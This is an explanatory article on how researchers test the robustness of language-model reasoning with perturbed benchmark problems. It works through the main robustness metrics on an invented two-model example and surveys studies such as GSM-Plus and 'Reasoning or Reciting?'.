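# Measuring the robustness of AI reasoning under different kinds of perturbation

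## What a perturbation test is and what kinds of change it makes

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that writes text in reply to text. Researchers usually measure how well such a model reasons with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers, and report its accuracy, the share of problems it answers correctly. In a perturbation test, the tester also changes each problem in a controlled way, for example by rewording it or adding an irrelevant sentence, and gives the model the changed version. The tester then compares the results with the baseline, which is the model's accuracy on the unchanged problems. If the results hold up, the model is robust to that kind of change. If they get worse, the tester has reason to suspect that the model's success depended on how the original problems were presented.

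A perturbation is any controlled change of this sort, whether to the problem, to its surroundings or to the model's own working.

### One problem in ten versions

Many tests of this kind use arithmetic word problems at the level of a primary school, because each has a single numerical answer that a computer can check. Take this one:

> A bakery packs muffins in boxes of 6. On Monday it sold 8 full boxes. It also sold 5 single muffins that day. How many muffins did the bakery sell on Monday?

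Eight boxes of 6 make 48, and 5 more make 53. Here are nine ways to change it.

| Change | Changed version | What a competent reasoner does |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | On Monday a bakery sold 8 full boxes of muffins, with 6 in each, plus 5 loose ones. What was its total muffin count for the day? | Answers 53 |
| Typing errors | A bakrey packs mufifns in boxes of 6. On Mnoday it sold 8 full boxs. It aslo sold 5 single muffins that day. How many mufins did the bakery sell on Monday? | Answers 53 |
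| Reformatting | (1) A bakery packs muffins in boxes of 6. (2) On Monday it sold 8 full boxes. (3) It also sold 5 single muffins that day. (4) How many muffins did the bakery sell on Monday? | Answers 53 |
| Distractor | The original, with this sentence before the question: The bakery also sold 7 loaves of bread on Monday. | Ignores the bread and answers 53 |
| Reordered premises | On Monday a bakery sold 5 single muffins. It also sold 8 full boxes of muffins that day. The bakery packs muffins in boxes of 6. How many muffins did the bakery sell on Monday? | Answers 53 |
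| New numbers | The original, with boxes of 4, 9 full boxes and 7 single muffins. | Uses the same method and answers 43 |
| Extra step | The original, with this sentence before the question: It also sold 2 trays of 10 muffins that day. | Adds 20 and answers 73 |
| Missing premise | The original, but the first sentence reads: A bakery packs muffins in boxes. | Points out that the box size is missing |
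| Impossible premise | The original, with this sentence before the question: The bakery had only 40 muffins to sell that day. | Points out that it cannot have sold 53 |

Li, Cui and colleagues (2024) built a whole benchmark, *GSM-Plus*, this way. They took the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, and produced eight variants of each. GPT-4 drafted the variants, and human annotators had to revise nearly 19% of them. In some of the faulty drafts, a supposed distractor changed the answer.

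A distractor is added information that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept every sentence of the original problem and inserted one more just before the question. They varied whether the new sentence shared the problem's topic, whether it mentioned someone connected with a character in the problem, and whether its number was similar in size (within a factor of ten) to those already there. The 7 loaves above are on topic and similar in size, which makes 60 a tempting wrong answer. One distractor from Li and colleagues comes close to being relevant. In a problem about selling eggs, the owner also feeds two eggs to a parrot, and a neighbour gives her two eggs to replace them. The answer stays the same only because the two amounts cancel, and a careful solver has to work that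 out before ignoring the sentence.

Reordering a word problem can change its answer, because many word problems tell a story in which the order of events matters. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) therefore excluded GSM8K problems that could not be reordered without changing the answer. In logic puzzles, the order of the rules never affects the conclusion, so they could also grade the shuffling on a scale from 1 to −1. A score of 1 means the rules appear in the order in which a proof uses them, 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means the rules appear in exact reverse.

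### What each kind of change touches

Rephrasing, typing errors and reformatting change the surface wording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) adds small oddities such as a run of spaces or quotation marks at either end of the prompt, the text that the model receives. Other surface changes are more drastic. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) moves a problem to a different setting but keeps the mathematics, so the bakery might become a hardware shop packing hinges. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) writes the problem backwards or in a zigzag across a grid, and tells the model how to decode it. The mathematics is unchanged, but the model must decode the problem before it can start solving it.

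Distractors change the context around a problem, and so does added length. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, pads problems with material that is on topic but unnecessary. For AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through tools such as databases and booking systems, the context also includes software. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, reorder the fields in a data record or rename the inputs that a tool expects. They classify faults, such as a tool timing out, separately.

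A third target is the instructions. The tester leaves the problem unchanged and appends a directive that conflicts with it. Golsefid grades these directives in five tiers, from a mild suggestion ("perhaps"), through a hint at the wrong operation and an open command to disregard something, to a line supposedly from an administrator. The original answer is still the expected one, but this is more debatable than in the other tests of this family. If a user writes "ignore the single muffins", a model that answers 48 has arguably followed instructions, and scoring 48 as a failure assumes that the added line has no authority.

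New numbers, extra steps and missing or impossible premises change the problem itself. Golsefid distinguishes five ways of making a question unanswerable: leaving out essential information, citing fabricated evidence, asking for a value that nobody can know yet, referring to an invented entity, and including an impossible premise. If essential information such as the box size is missing, the solver gets stuck at the multiplication. With an impossible premise, such as the bakery having only 40 muffins, the solver can finish the arithmetic and get 53, and has to reconsider that result to see that it cannot be true.

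Finally, a tester can leave the prompt unchanged and alter the reasoning trace, the written steps that a model produces before its answer. For example, the tester could stop a model partway through the bakery problem, insert the line "8 boxes of 6 make 42", and let it continue. A competent reasoner should notice the error and recover. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted traces at five points between 10% and 90% of their length and made seven kinds of change. The two harmless changes were a paraphrase of the trace so far and a step written by another model. The two kinds of noise were random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The three misleading changes were a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, and the start of a train of thought on an unrelated topic. Each model continued from its own earlier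 reasoning. In the test defined in *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), the tester instead starts from a correct worked solution, corrupts it (with an arithmetic error or a skipped step, for example) and gives it to the model along with the problem. Spotting an error in someone else's working may well be a different skill from spotting one in your own, so results from the two designs need not agree.

### Changes that keep the answer and changes that do not

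Perturbations can also be divided, independently of these categories, into meaning-preserving and answer-changing ones. A meaning-preserving perturbation leaves the correct answer and the information needed to reach it unchanged. An answer-changing perturbation makes the old answer or the old method wrong, or leaves the problem with no answer. The first five rows of the table list meaning-preserving perturbations, and the last four list answer-changing ones.

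The difference matters because a model should keep its answer after a harmless change but revise it after a change that alters the problem. A program that always printed "53" would pass the first five rows and fail the other four. Benchmarks often contain both kinds of change. *GSM-SEM* (2026) points out that many of the changes in GSM-Plus alter the underlying computation and so need new correct answers. A single average over such a benchmark mixes the ability to ignore harmless changes with the ability to respond to ones that alter the problem.

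For Romanou and colleagues, a change preserves meaning if the expected answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost, even if the tone or style changes. They concede that a model may process a misspelt question very differently, because it reads text in fragments called tokens and may split the two versions in different places, but they argue that a user expects the same answer either way. To check their four riskiest changes, which included typing errors and deleted words, they had GPT-5 judge 2,400 altered questions, and it flagged five. The problems typically came from splitting a phrase such as "greater than" or deleting a small word that linked two quantities.

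Changing the numbers in a problem changes the correct answer but not the method, so a good reasoner should do about as well whether the boxes hold 6 muffins or 4. But a number like 6,417 also makes the arithmetic harder. Golikov and colleagues object that when a model fails after the numbers change, nobody can tell whether its reasoning or its arithmetic was at fault, so they leave all values unchanged.

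### Robustness, accuracy, chance and attack

Robustness is easy to confuse with three neighbouring things.

Robustness is different from accuracy. Suppose one model solves 40% of the original problems and 40% of the misspelt ones, while another drops from 95% to 80%. The first is more robust to typing errors, though almost anyone would still prefer the second. Rabanser and colleagues also treat robustness as separate from raw capability, arguing that a modest system can be dependable within its limits. Whether the two vary independently in practice is an empirical question, and the answer is disputed.

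Another is run-to-run variation, the differences between a model's answers when the same input is repeated. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so *ReasonBENCH* (2025) treats a benchmark score as an estimate from a random process. Answers can still vary with the randomness turned off. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that a server handles requests in batches, the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the output can vary with batch size. So if a model answers 53 to the clean bakery problem and 60 to the misspelt one, that single pair is weak evidence that the misspelling caused the difference, because the model might have answered 60 to the clean version on the next try.

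Testers deal with this in different ways. von Recum and colleagues had each model continue eight times from every altered trace, and their main measure counts a case as a success if at least five continuations reach the right answer. Štefánik and colleagues plan to exclude problems that a model does not solve reliably in the first place. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so their estimate of sensitivity to wording includes some chance variation, and they present the estimate as an upper bound.

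Another kind of robustness is resistance to an attacker who searches for the worst possible input. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) gives the classic statement from image recognition research, using a classifier f, an image x and its correct label y. For common corruptions c, such as blur or snow, robustness is the average over c of P(f(c(x)) = y), the probability that the classifier still gets the label right. Adversarial robustness is the minimum of P(f(x + δ) = y) over every alteration δ that stays within a small budget. The average can be much higher than the minimum. A model that solves the bakery problem with 19 out of 20 distractors scores 95% on average, but it fails every time an attacker uses the twentieth.

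Most of the tests described here are of the average kind, and Rabanser and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks. But some tests include changes chosen to make models fail. To speed up their work, Chen and colleagues had a program try different sentence orders until a model failed, then used that order if it left the correct answer unchanged. Their reordered word problems therefore favour orders that models fail on, and accuracy on them is probably lower than it would be with random shuffling. Štefánik and colleagues also include edits by expert mathematicians, who exploit conventions and unstated assumptions to mislead a model without changing the correct answer.

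### Where the tests come from

The approach owes much to behavioural testing of software, in which the tester compares inputs with outputs without looking inside the program. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed this idea in *Beyond Accuracy*. Their tool, CheckList, had three types of test. A minimum functionality test was a batch of simple cases with known answers. An invariance test made a change that should not affect the output. For example, swapping two letters in a tweet to an airline should not change whether a program classes the tweet as positive or negative. A directional expectation test made a change with a known effect, so that adding "You are lame." should not make the program rate the tweet as more positive. Today's meaning-preserving perturbations descend from invariance tests, and many answer-changing ones descend from directional tests. Researchers had already added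 distracting sentences to reading-comprehension passages in 2017 and rewritten arithmetic problems in 2021. Perturbed mathematics became its own line of research from 2023 on, beginning with the distractors of Shi and colleagues, who tested Codex and GPT-3.5, models now several generations old. GSM-Plus, the reordering study and GSM-Symbolic, which generates new problems from templates, followed in 2024. By 2026, testers such as Golikov and colleagues had moved on to competition mathematics because the strongest models made few errors on the grade-school sets.

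CheckList presented its results as a grid, with linguistic abilities down the side, types of test across the top and a separate failure rate in each cell. This design did not assume that a program that did well in one cell would do well in the next. Treating a model's "robustness" as a single property assumes something like that, but it is not obvious how well a model's performance under one kind of change predicts its performance under others. A model might answer 53 to the misspelt bakery problem, and 53 again when the loaves of bread are added, yet fail to object when the box size is missing or to catch a false step in its own working.

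## The main robustness scores, worked out on one set of answers

CheckList reported its results as a grid. Later studies usually reduce the grid to one or a few numbers, but in different ways, so two papers that both report "robustness" may have measured different things. Computing all the common scores on the same answers makes these differences easier to see.

This example uses two invented models, A and B, and ten word problems. Each problem comes in four versions: the original, a rephrased one, one with a distractor and one with typing errors. All three changes preserve the meaning, so the right answer stays the same. Both models solve problems 1 to 9 in their original form, and neither solves problem 10 in any version. Model A also misses problem 1 when it is rephrased, problem 2 with the distractor and problem 3 with typing errors. Model B's only other misses are problems 1, 2 and 3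 with the distractor.

| Problem | A, original | A, rephrased | A, distractor | A, typos | B, original | B, rephrased | B, distractor | B, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| 4 to 9 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 10 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 60% | 90% |

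Model A has a little trouble with everything, and model B has one serious weakness. Most of the usual scores miss this:

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy under the three perturbations | 80% | 80% |
| Mean accuracy drop | 10 points | 10 points |
| Mean retention ratio | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Flip rate | 3 in 27 | 3 in 27 |
| Problems right under all four conditions | 6 in 10 | 6 in 10 |
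| Brittleness share | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Worst-condition accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Range over all four conditions | 10 points | 30 points |
| Robustness profile (rephrased, distractor, typos) | 80, 80, 80 | 90, 60, 90 |

The first six rows are the same for both models because A and B solve the same originals and, for each problem, get the same number of versions right: three out of four for problems 1 to 3, all four for problems 4 to 9, and none for problem 10. A score that uses only this information cannot distinguish A from B. Telling them apart requires scoring each condition separately.

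In the formulas below, a₀ is the baseline accuracy and aⱼ is the accuracy under perturbation j.

### Accuracy drop and retention ratio

The accuracy drop is a subtraction:

> accuracy drop = a₀ − aⱼ

Model A drops 10 points under each of the three perturbations, and model B drops 0, 30 and 0. Each point is one extra failure per hundred problems when the inputs change. Papers differ in which drop they report. Romanou and colleagues sort their perturbations into groups and report the largest drop in each group. If the three perturbations here formed one group, the reported drop would be 10 points for A and 30 for B, whereas the mean drop is 10 for both.

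A drop also needs an error bar, which can be made smaller by comparing results problem by problem, since the same problems appear in both conditions. Suppose a model falls from 90% to 80% on 100 problems by losing ten and gaining none. The standard error of the drop would be 5 points if the two accuracies came from separate sets of problems, but it is 3 points when the problems are paired. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends the same pairing for comparisons between models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing the problems and averaging over repeated answers reduces that to between 2 and 4 points.

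The retention ratio divides instead:

> retention ratio = aⱼ / a₀

The ratio of perturbed to original accuracy is 80/90, or 0.89, for A under every perturbation. For B it is 1, 0.67 and 1, which also averages 0.89. *Too Big to Fool* (2024) gives the case for using a ratio rather than a difference. A fall from 80% to 75% and a fall from 60% to 55% are both 5 points, but the first model has lost 6.25% of its successes and the second 8.33%, so the second has the larger relative loss. That comparison is fair if successes are what matter. If failures are what matter, the order reverses, because the first model's failures have risen by 25%, from 20 to 25 in a hundred, and the second's by only 12.5%, from 40 to 45. Someone who has to correct the errors would notice the change in the first model more. Readers can choose between these comparisons only if both accuracies are published with the ratio.

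The retention ratio is erratic when the baseline is low. Losing one problem gives a ratio of 0.89 for a model that originally solved nine out of ten, but 0.5 for a model that solved two. The distortion is worse when the perturbation raises the score. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, examine the performance drop rate, which is 1 minus the retention ratio. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a drop rate of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −700%. If the baseline is zero and the model has any success after the perturbation, the rate is undefined. This happens often when the tester computes the rate problem by problem, because the score on a single original is either 0 or 1. Earlier studies left these problems out, and so discarded cases in which the perturbation had helped.

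As a replacement, Ackerman and colleagues propose Cohen's h, a standard statistic for comparing two proportions p and p′:

> h = 2 arcsin √p′ − 2 arcsin √p

Cohen's h divided by π ranges from −1 to 1. Reversing a change flips only the sign, so the fall from 0.8 to 0.1 scores −0.5 and the matching rise scores 0.5. There are also conventional thresholds for a "small" or "large" h, but few readers can translate a value of h into problems solved.

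Guessing causes a different problem, which no formula can fix. On questions with four options, a model that scores 30% can hardly fall below the 25% expected from blind guessing, so its retention ratio will stay above about 0.83 however badly the perturbation disrupts its reasoning.

Rabanser and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, compute it separately for software faults, changed environments and rephrased instructions, and average the three with equal weight. The cap prevents a gain in one place from hiding a loss in another. It also lowers the average when the baseline is noisy. For example, if chance produces ratios of 1.5 and 0.5, they average 1 without the cap and 0.75 with it. Rabanser and colleagues describe dividing by the baseline as one of several possible options, and advise users to check the individual metrics that matter for their application. Models A and B have the same equal-weight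 average, so it doesn't show how they differ.

### Flip rate

The flip rate counts right answers that become wrong:

> flip rate = (pairs right on the original and wrong on the variant) / (pairs right on the original)

Each pair is one problem under one perturbation. Nine solved problems under three perturbations make 27 pairs, and each model flips three of them, or 11%.

*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) defines a flip this way, but its percentages appear to be shares of all pairs, including those where the model got the original wrong. It lists 305 flips for Mistral-7B, which is 45.1% of its 677 pairs. By that count, A and B would have a rate of 3 in 30, or 10%. The difference is small here, but it grows as models get weaker. A model that solves only a fifth of the originals can flip on at most 20% of all pairs, so its weakness will make it look stable.

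Flips and drops are linked. Let f be the flip rate under one perturbation and g the share of wrong answers that the perturbation turns right. Then

> aⱼ = a₀(1 − f) + (1 − a₀)g

and the accuracy drop is a₀f − (1 − a₀)g. Neither A nor B ever gains an answer, so g is zero and the retention ratio is exactly 1 − f. Now imagine a third model that loses problem 1 when it is rephrased but solves problem 10 for the first time. Its accuracy stays at 90%, its drop is zero and its retention ratio is 1, yet it has flipped one right answer in nine.

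Gains and losses often cancel in this way. Ackerman and colleagues computed their normalised effect for each question both with and without its sign. For Llama 3 70B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the signed average was −0.04 and the unsigned average was 0.15. Many answers had changed, but the changes went in both directions and left only a small net loss.

Other papers count any change of answer as a flip, even from one wrong answer to another. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) does this. In its results, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers under one type of perturbation, but Qwen lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8. Qwen had more often changed one wrong answer to another. Such changes don't lower accuracy, but they are worth counting because a user who asks twice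 and gets two different wrong answers learns something useful about the model.

Some flips come from run-to-run variation rather than the perturbation, and measuring the flip rate on exact repeats helps estimate how many. *MAWILE* (2026) does this for models that grade other models' work. On one dataset, Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict on 0.3–0.4% of exact repeats and on 13.8–16.0% of items after meaning-preserving changes, so run-to-run variation explains very little of the second figure.

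### Worst condition, range and profile

Two scores pick out single conditions:

> worst-condition accuracy = the lowest aⱼ
>
> range = the highest accuracy − the lowest accuracy

These are the first scores that differ between the models. Model A never falls below 80%, while model B falls to 60%. The score in the worst condition matters most to someone who cannot control what kind of input the model receives.

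The range depends on whether the tester counts the original among the conditions. A's range is 10 points with the original included and zero without it, because A does equally badly under all three perturbations. Romanou and colleagues define the range over the perturbed versions in a group, but their figures fit a range that includes the original. Under their word-level changes, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 72.15% and 78.45%, a span of 6.30 points. They report a range of 6.49 points, which is the difference between the lowest score and the clean baseline of 78.64%.

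Both scores depend on extreme results, which get worse as the tester adds conditions, partly by chance. A single odd condition can determine either score. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, tried ten ways of wording the instructions, and one of them, which demanded a one-letter reply, sharply lowered every model's accuracy on two of their three benchmarks. They left it out of the analysis to avoid exaggerating their results. Because the best-to-worst spread is sensitive to extremes, *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) uses the standard deviation across wordings instead. Over the three perturbations here, that would be 0 points for A and 14 for B.

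SCORE varies the wording of the instructions, the order of the answer options and the random seed, and routinely reports the minimum and maximum accuracy alongside the mean and a consistency rate. On AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, Yi-1.5 34B and Llama 3 70B had similar best results, at 71.1% and 72.4%, but their worst results were further apart, at 60.6% and 68.8%.

The range does not show which condition has the lowest accuracy. A model with accuracies of 90, 90 and 60 has the same worst-condition accuracy and the same range as model B, but its lowest score is for typing errors. Only the robustness profile, the list of separate scores, shows this difference.

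Users can also apply their own weights to the profile. If a share w of incoming questions contain a distractor and the rest are rephrased or misspelt, model B will solve 90 − 30w percent of them and model A 80 percent, so B is the better choice as long as w is below one third. The two models have equal averages in the table because the three perturbations were tested equally often, which amounts to assuming that a third of real questions contain distractors. A profile has two drawbacks. Each entry is based on fewer answers than the average is, so it is noisier, and the profile ranks one model above another only if that model is at least as good in every entry.

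### Consistency across variants

All-variants consistency is the share of problems on which a model gives the same answer under every variant. A stricter form also requires the answer to be correct, and both models score six in ten on it. Without that requirement, a model scores seven in ten if it gives the same wrong answer to problem 10 every time, and six in ten if its wrong answer changes.

The strict form suits cases where a problem may appear in any wording and must be answered correctly in all of them. But its score falls as the number of variants grows. If a model has an independent 5% chance of failing each variant of a problem, it gets all of them right 86% of the time with three variants, but only 29% of the time with 24, the number in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026). Two consistency figures are comparable only if they come from the same number of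 variants of similar difficulty.

The consistency rate of Nalbandyan and colleagues is gentler. It takes every pair of answers to the same problem and gives the share of pairs that agree:

> consistency rate = average over problems of (agreeing pairs / all pairs)

Four answers make six pairs. On problem 1, three of model A's answers match and one differs, so three of the six pairs agree, a score of 0.5. If model A always gives the same wrong answer to problem 10, its average over the ten problems is (3 × 0.5 + 7 × 1)/10, or 0.85. Model B has the same average.

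The rate can show changes in a model's answers that accuracy misses. Nalbandyan and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B five times on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, changing only the random seed and leaving the questions unperturbed. Accuracy varied by only 2.32 points, but just 54.4% of the answer pairs agreed, and the model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 37.9% of the questions.

The consistency rate doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct. A model that replied "C" to everything would be perfectly consistent, so *Flip-Flop Consistency* reports task performance alongside agreement. In the same seed test, Qwen-2 7B, the smallest model and one with low accuracy, had the highest consistency rates, 92.5% on MMLU-Pro and 95.8% on AGIEval. Still, Nalbandyan and colleagues say that if two models are equally accurate, the one that repeats its mistakes is arguably preferable.

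### The brittleness share

The brittleness share is the fraction of the variation in whether a model's answers are right that arises because the model solves one version of a problem and misses another. The rest of the variation arises because some problems are harder for the model than others.

To separate the two, let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the model solves problem i under condition j and 0 if it doesn't. Let pᵢ be the share of problem i's versions that it solves, and p the share of all answers that are right. For any answer,

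> cᵢⱼ − p = (pᵢ − p) + (cᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

The first bracket says how much easier or harder problem i is than average, and the second how this version differs from the others. Square both sides and average over all the answers. The left side becomes the total variance. On the right, the squared brackets become the variance between problems and the mean variance within problems. There is also a cross term, 2(pᵢ − p)(cᵢⱼ − pᵢ), but it averages to zero, because the deviations from a problem's own mean always add up to zero. This leaves

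> total variance = variance between problems + mean variance within problems

Since every answer scores 0 or 1, the total is p(1 − p), and the variance within problem i is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Each invented model gets 33 of its 40 answers right, so p is 0.825 and the total variance is 0.825 × 0.175 = 0.1444. Problems 1 to 3 each have pᵢ = 0.75 and a variance of 0.1875. The other seven have the same result in every version, so their variance is 0. The mean variance within problems is therefore 3 × 0.1875/10 = 0.0563, which leaves 0.0881 between problems. The brittleness share is 0.0563/0.1444 = 0.39.

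Statisticians call this identity the law of total variance. Wang applies it to repeated answers to the same question, so the part within questions measures run-to-run variation. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues take a similar approach but use perturbed versions of each question instead of repeated answers. Their full derivation splits the variance into three parts: between problems, between versions after averaging over runs, and between runs of the same version. With one run per version, the last two parts can't be separated, so a model that ignored wording entirely but solved problems 1 to 3 three times out of four by luck could produce a grid just like A's.

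Brittlebench covers eight existing benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. The other two, GSM8K and HumanEval, require the model to write a solution or a program. Its 15 perturbations fall into four groups: those that alter words, pad the ends of the prompt, add material such as a persona or an emotional appeal, or paraphrase the question. The main tests used eight models. Two were commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which have since been superseded. The other six have public weights, with three from the Llama family and three from the Qwen family. GPT-5 ran with minimal internal reasoning. The whole study took more than 1,800 runs.

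Romanou and colleagues calculate each model's within-problem share of variance by adding up its within-problem variances across the benchmarks and dividing by the sum of its total variances, so benchmarks on which the model's results vary more count for more. The share was roughly half for most of the open-weight models, large and small. It was lower for the commercial models but still over 25%, and their total variance was also smaller. When calculated by benchmark, the share was above half for MMLU and GPQA, while most of the variance on the other four multiple-choice sets was between problems.

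Variance within problems can make up half of the total variance even when perturbations lower accuracy only slightly. Suppose that perturbations only turned right answers wrong. Then the variance within a problem the model originally solved, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), could not exceed 1 − pᵢ, the fraction of its versions that the model got wrong, and the mean variance within problems could not exceed the mean accuracy drop. With no worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B lost only about 2.6 points, or 0.026, on average over all 15 perturbations. At accuracies around 64%, total variance is near 0.2, so one-way losses could explain perhaps an eighth of it. The reported share is about half. Most of the within-problem variance therefore seems to come from answers that change in both directions, including problems that the model misses in their original form and solves in an altered one, although some of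 it may be due to chance.

The share is also a poor guide to how often a model fails. Suppose a model answers 100 problems in four versions each and makes one mistake in the 400 answers. Its total variance is tiny, but three quarters of it lies within the problem it missed, so its brittleness share is 0.75, nearly twice A's. A model that guesses at random can also have a high share. It is equally likely to get any problem right, so its share approaches 1 as the number of versions grows. Romanou and colleagues suggest a related effect for MMLU and GPQA, where if many models have become similarly competent at a benchmark, they differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording.

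The share also depends on which perturbations are used. Leaving the original versions out of the invented grid raises it from 0.39 to 0.42 with no change in either model. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that a harsher set of perturbations raises the share mechanically. It is therefore not a fixed property of a model, though it can be compared between models tested on the same set. The calculation also misses every switch from one wrong answer to another, because it uses only whether each answer is right or wrong.

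### Severity curves and the collapse point

All the scores so far treat a perturbation as present or absent. A severity curve plots accuracy against the strength of the perturbation, which shows whether accuracy falls gradually or drops sharply at some point. For the invented models, suppose that the tester grades distractors from level 1 to level 5 and that the one used above was level 3. The magnitude in the second row is the share of the text that the perturbation changes.

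| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Model A's accuracy | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Model B's accuracy | 90% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 50% |

Golsefid summarises such a curve in two numbers. The first, Stability, is an average in which stronger perturbations count for more:

> Stability = sum of (correctness × magnitude) / sum of magnitudes

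Model A has a stability score of 79%, compared with a plain average accuracy of 82% over the five levels. Model B scores 61%, compared with 68%. Stability is lower than plain accuracy when failures are concentrated among the stronger perturbations. The two are equal when failures are spread evenly across the levels or when every test has the same magnitude.

The score then depends on how the tester measures magnitude. Golsefid uses 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters in the two texts and T is their combined length. Adding the sentence about 7 loaves to the muffin problem gives a magnitude of about 0.14. Doubling the problem's length with a description of the shop window would give 0.33, so that test would count more than twice as much, though the sentence about loaves is surely more likely to mislead a model. The measure is easy to reproduce, but it reflects how much the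 text changes, not how much harder the problem becomes.

The second number is the collapse point, the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own baseline:

> collapse point = the lowest k for which accuracy at level k < 0.8 × a₀

With a baseline of 90%, the threshold is 72%, so model A collapses at level 5 and model B at level 3. A model that stays above its threshold at every level has no collapse point. Golsefid computes a separate collapse point for each kind of perturbation, so these scores also form a profile, and finds that models break at different levels under different kinds.

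Tying the threshold to the baseline makes strong and weak models easier to compare, but low baselines are again a problem. On four-option questions, a model with a baseline of 30% has a threshold of 24%, just below the 25% expected from guessing, so it might never collapse. Lucky guesses are rare on Golsefid's arithmetic problems, which require a written number. The 80% cut-off is a convention, and small differences near it can decide the result. With one more correct answer at level 5, model A would have no collapse point.

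Levels are not comparable between kinds of perturbation either. For most kinds, Golsefid assigns the level from the magnitude of the change measured in the finished text, so a test meant for level 3 but measured at level 2 counts as level 2. But each kind has its own bands, so level 3 for typing errors is a different amount of change from level 3 for distractors. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) addresses this problem by having a language model rate the strength of changes to the question and to the reasoning trace on one scale. It then plots the share of answers that change at each strength, so the two kinds of change can be compared at equal strength.

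A collapse point also suggests that accuracy stays below the threshold at higher levels of perturbation, which holds only if the curve keeps falling. When Romanou and colleagues increased the number of typing errors in a prompt, accuracy fell fairly steadily. When they added more spaces or line breaks at its ends, accuracy rose and fell, so on a curve like that it may climb back above the threshold after the collapse point.

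## The view that a real reasoner passes every variation

All of these scores come in degrees. On one view, though, the only result that matters is whether a model passes every variation, because a system that really reasons would. The argument runs as follows:

On this view, reasoning about a problem means working out the answer from its structure, meaning the quantities in it and the relations between them. A harmless change, such as a new name or an irrelevant sentence, leaves that structure alone, so a system that reasons and solves the original problem would also solve the changed one. A model that solves the original but misses the changed version would therefore not have been reasoning from the structure.

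The structure of the bakery problem is 8 × 6 + 5. If a model answers 53 without the 7 loaves of bread and 60 with them, it may have reached 53 by some other route, such as using every number in the problem, which works until the problem includes an irrelevant number. Since line 3 covers every harmless change, a single counterexample breaks it. Robustness then becomes a yes-or-no property, and in principle a drop of 2 points counts against a model as much as a drop of 60. The argument also applies when the numbers are changed, since the method stays the same.

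### Three experiments

An early result from Shi and colleagues supports this argument. They built GSM-IC, a set of 58,052 variants of 100 easy GSM8K problems, by adding one irrelevant sentence to each variant. Besides average accuracy, they reported the share of the 100 problems on which a model solved every variant, the strict form of all-variants consistency. With basic prompts, that share never exceeded 18%.

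This score is harsh because one wrong answer among a problem's many variants fails the whole problem. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information also helped, as did taking a majority vote over several solutions. A one-sentence instruction can't teach a model arithmetic, so some of the failures must have come from how the model interpreted the question. The gain from voting suggests that other failures did not recur on every attempt.

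Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of a task instead of its wording. In 11 tasks they compared the usual conditions with less common ones that call for the same procedure. Models had to place chords on a guitar with altered tuning, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and run programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. In the arithmetic task, they had to add two-digit numbers in different bases. Base 9 has no digit above 8, so 35 + 26 is 62 instead of 61, but the solver still adds the columns and carries. To check that a model had taken in the new rule, Wu and colleagues also asked an easier question under it, such as which number follows a given one. These are GPT-4's results when told to think step by step, in percent:

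| Task | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Two-digit addition | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
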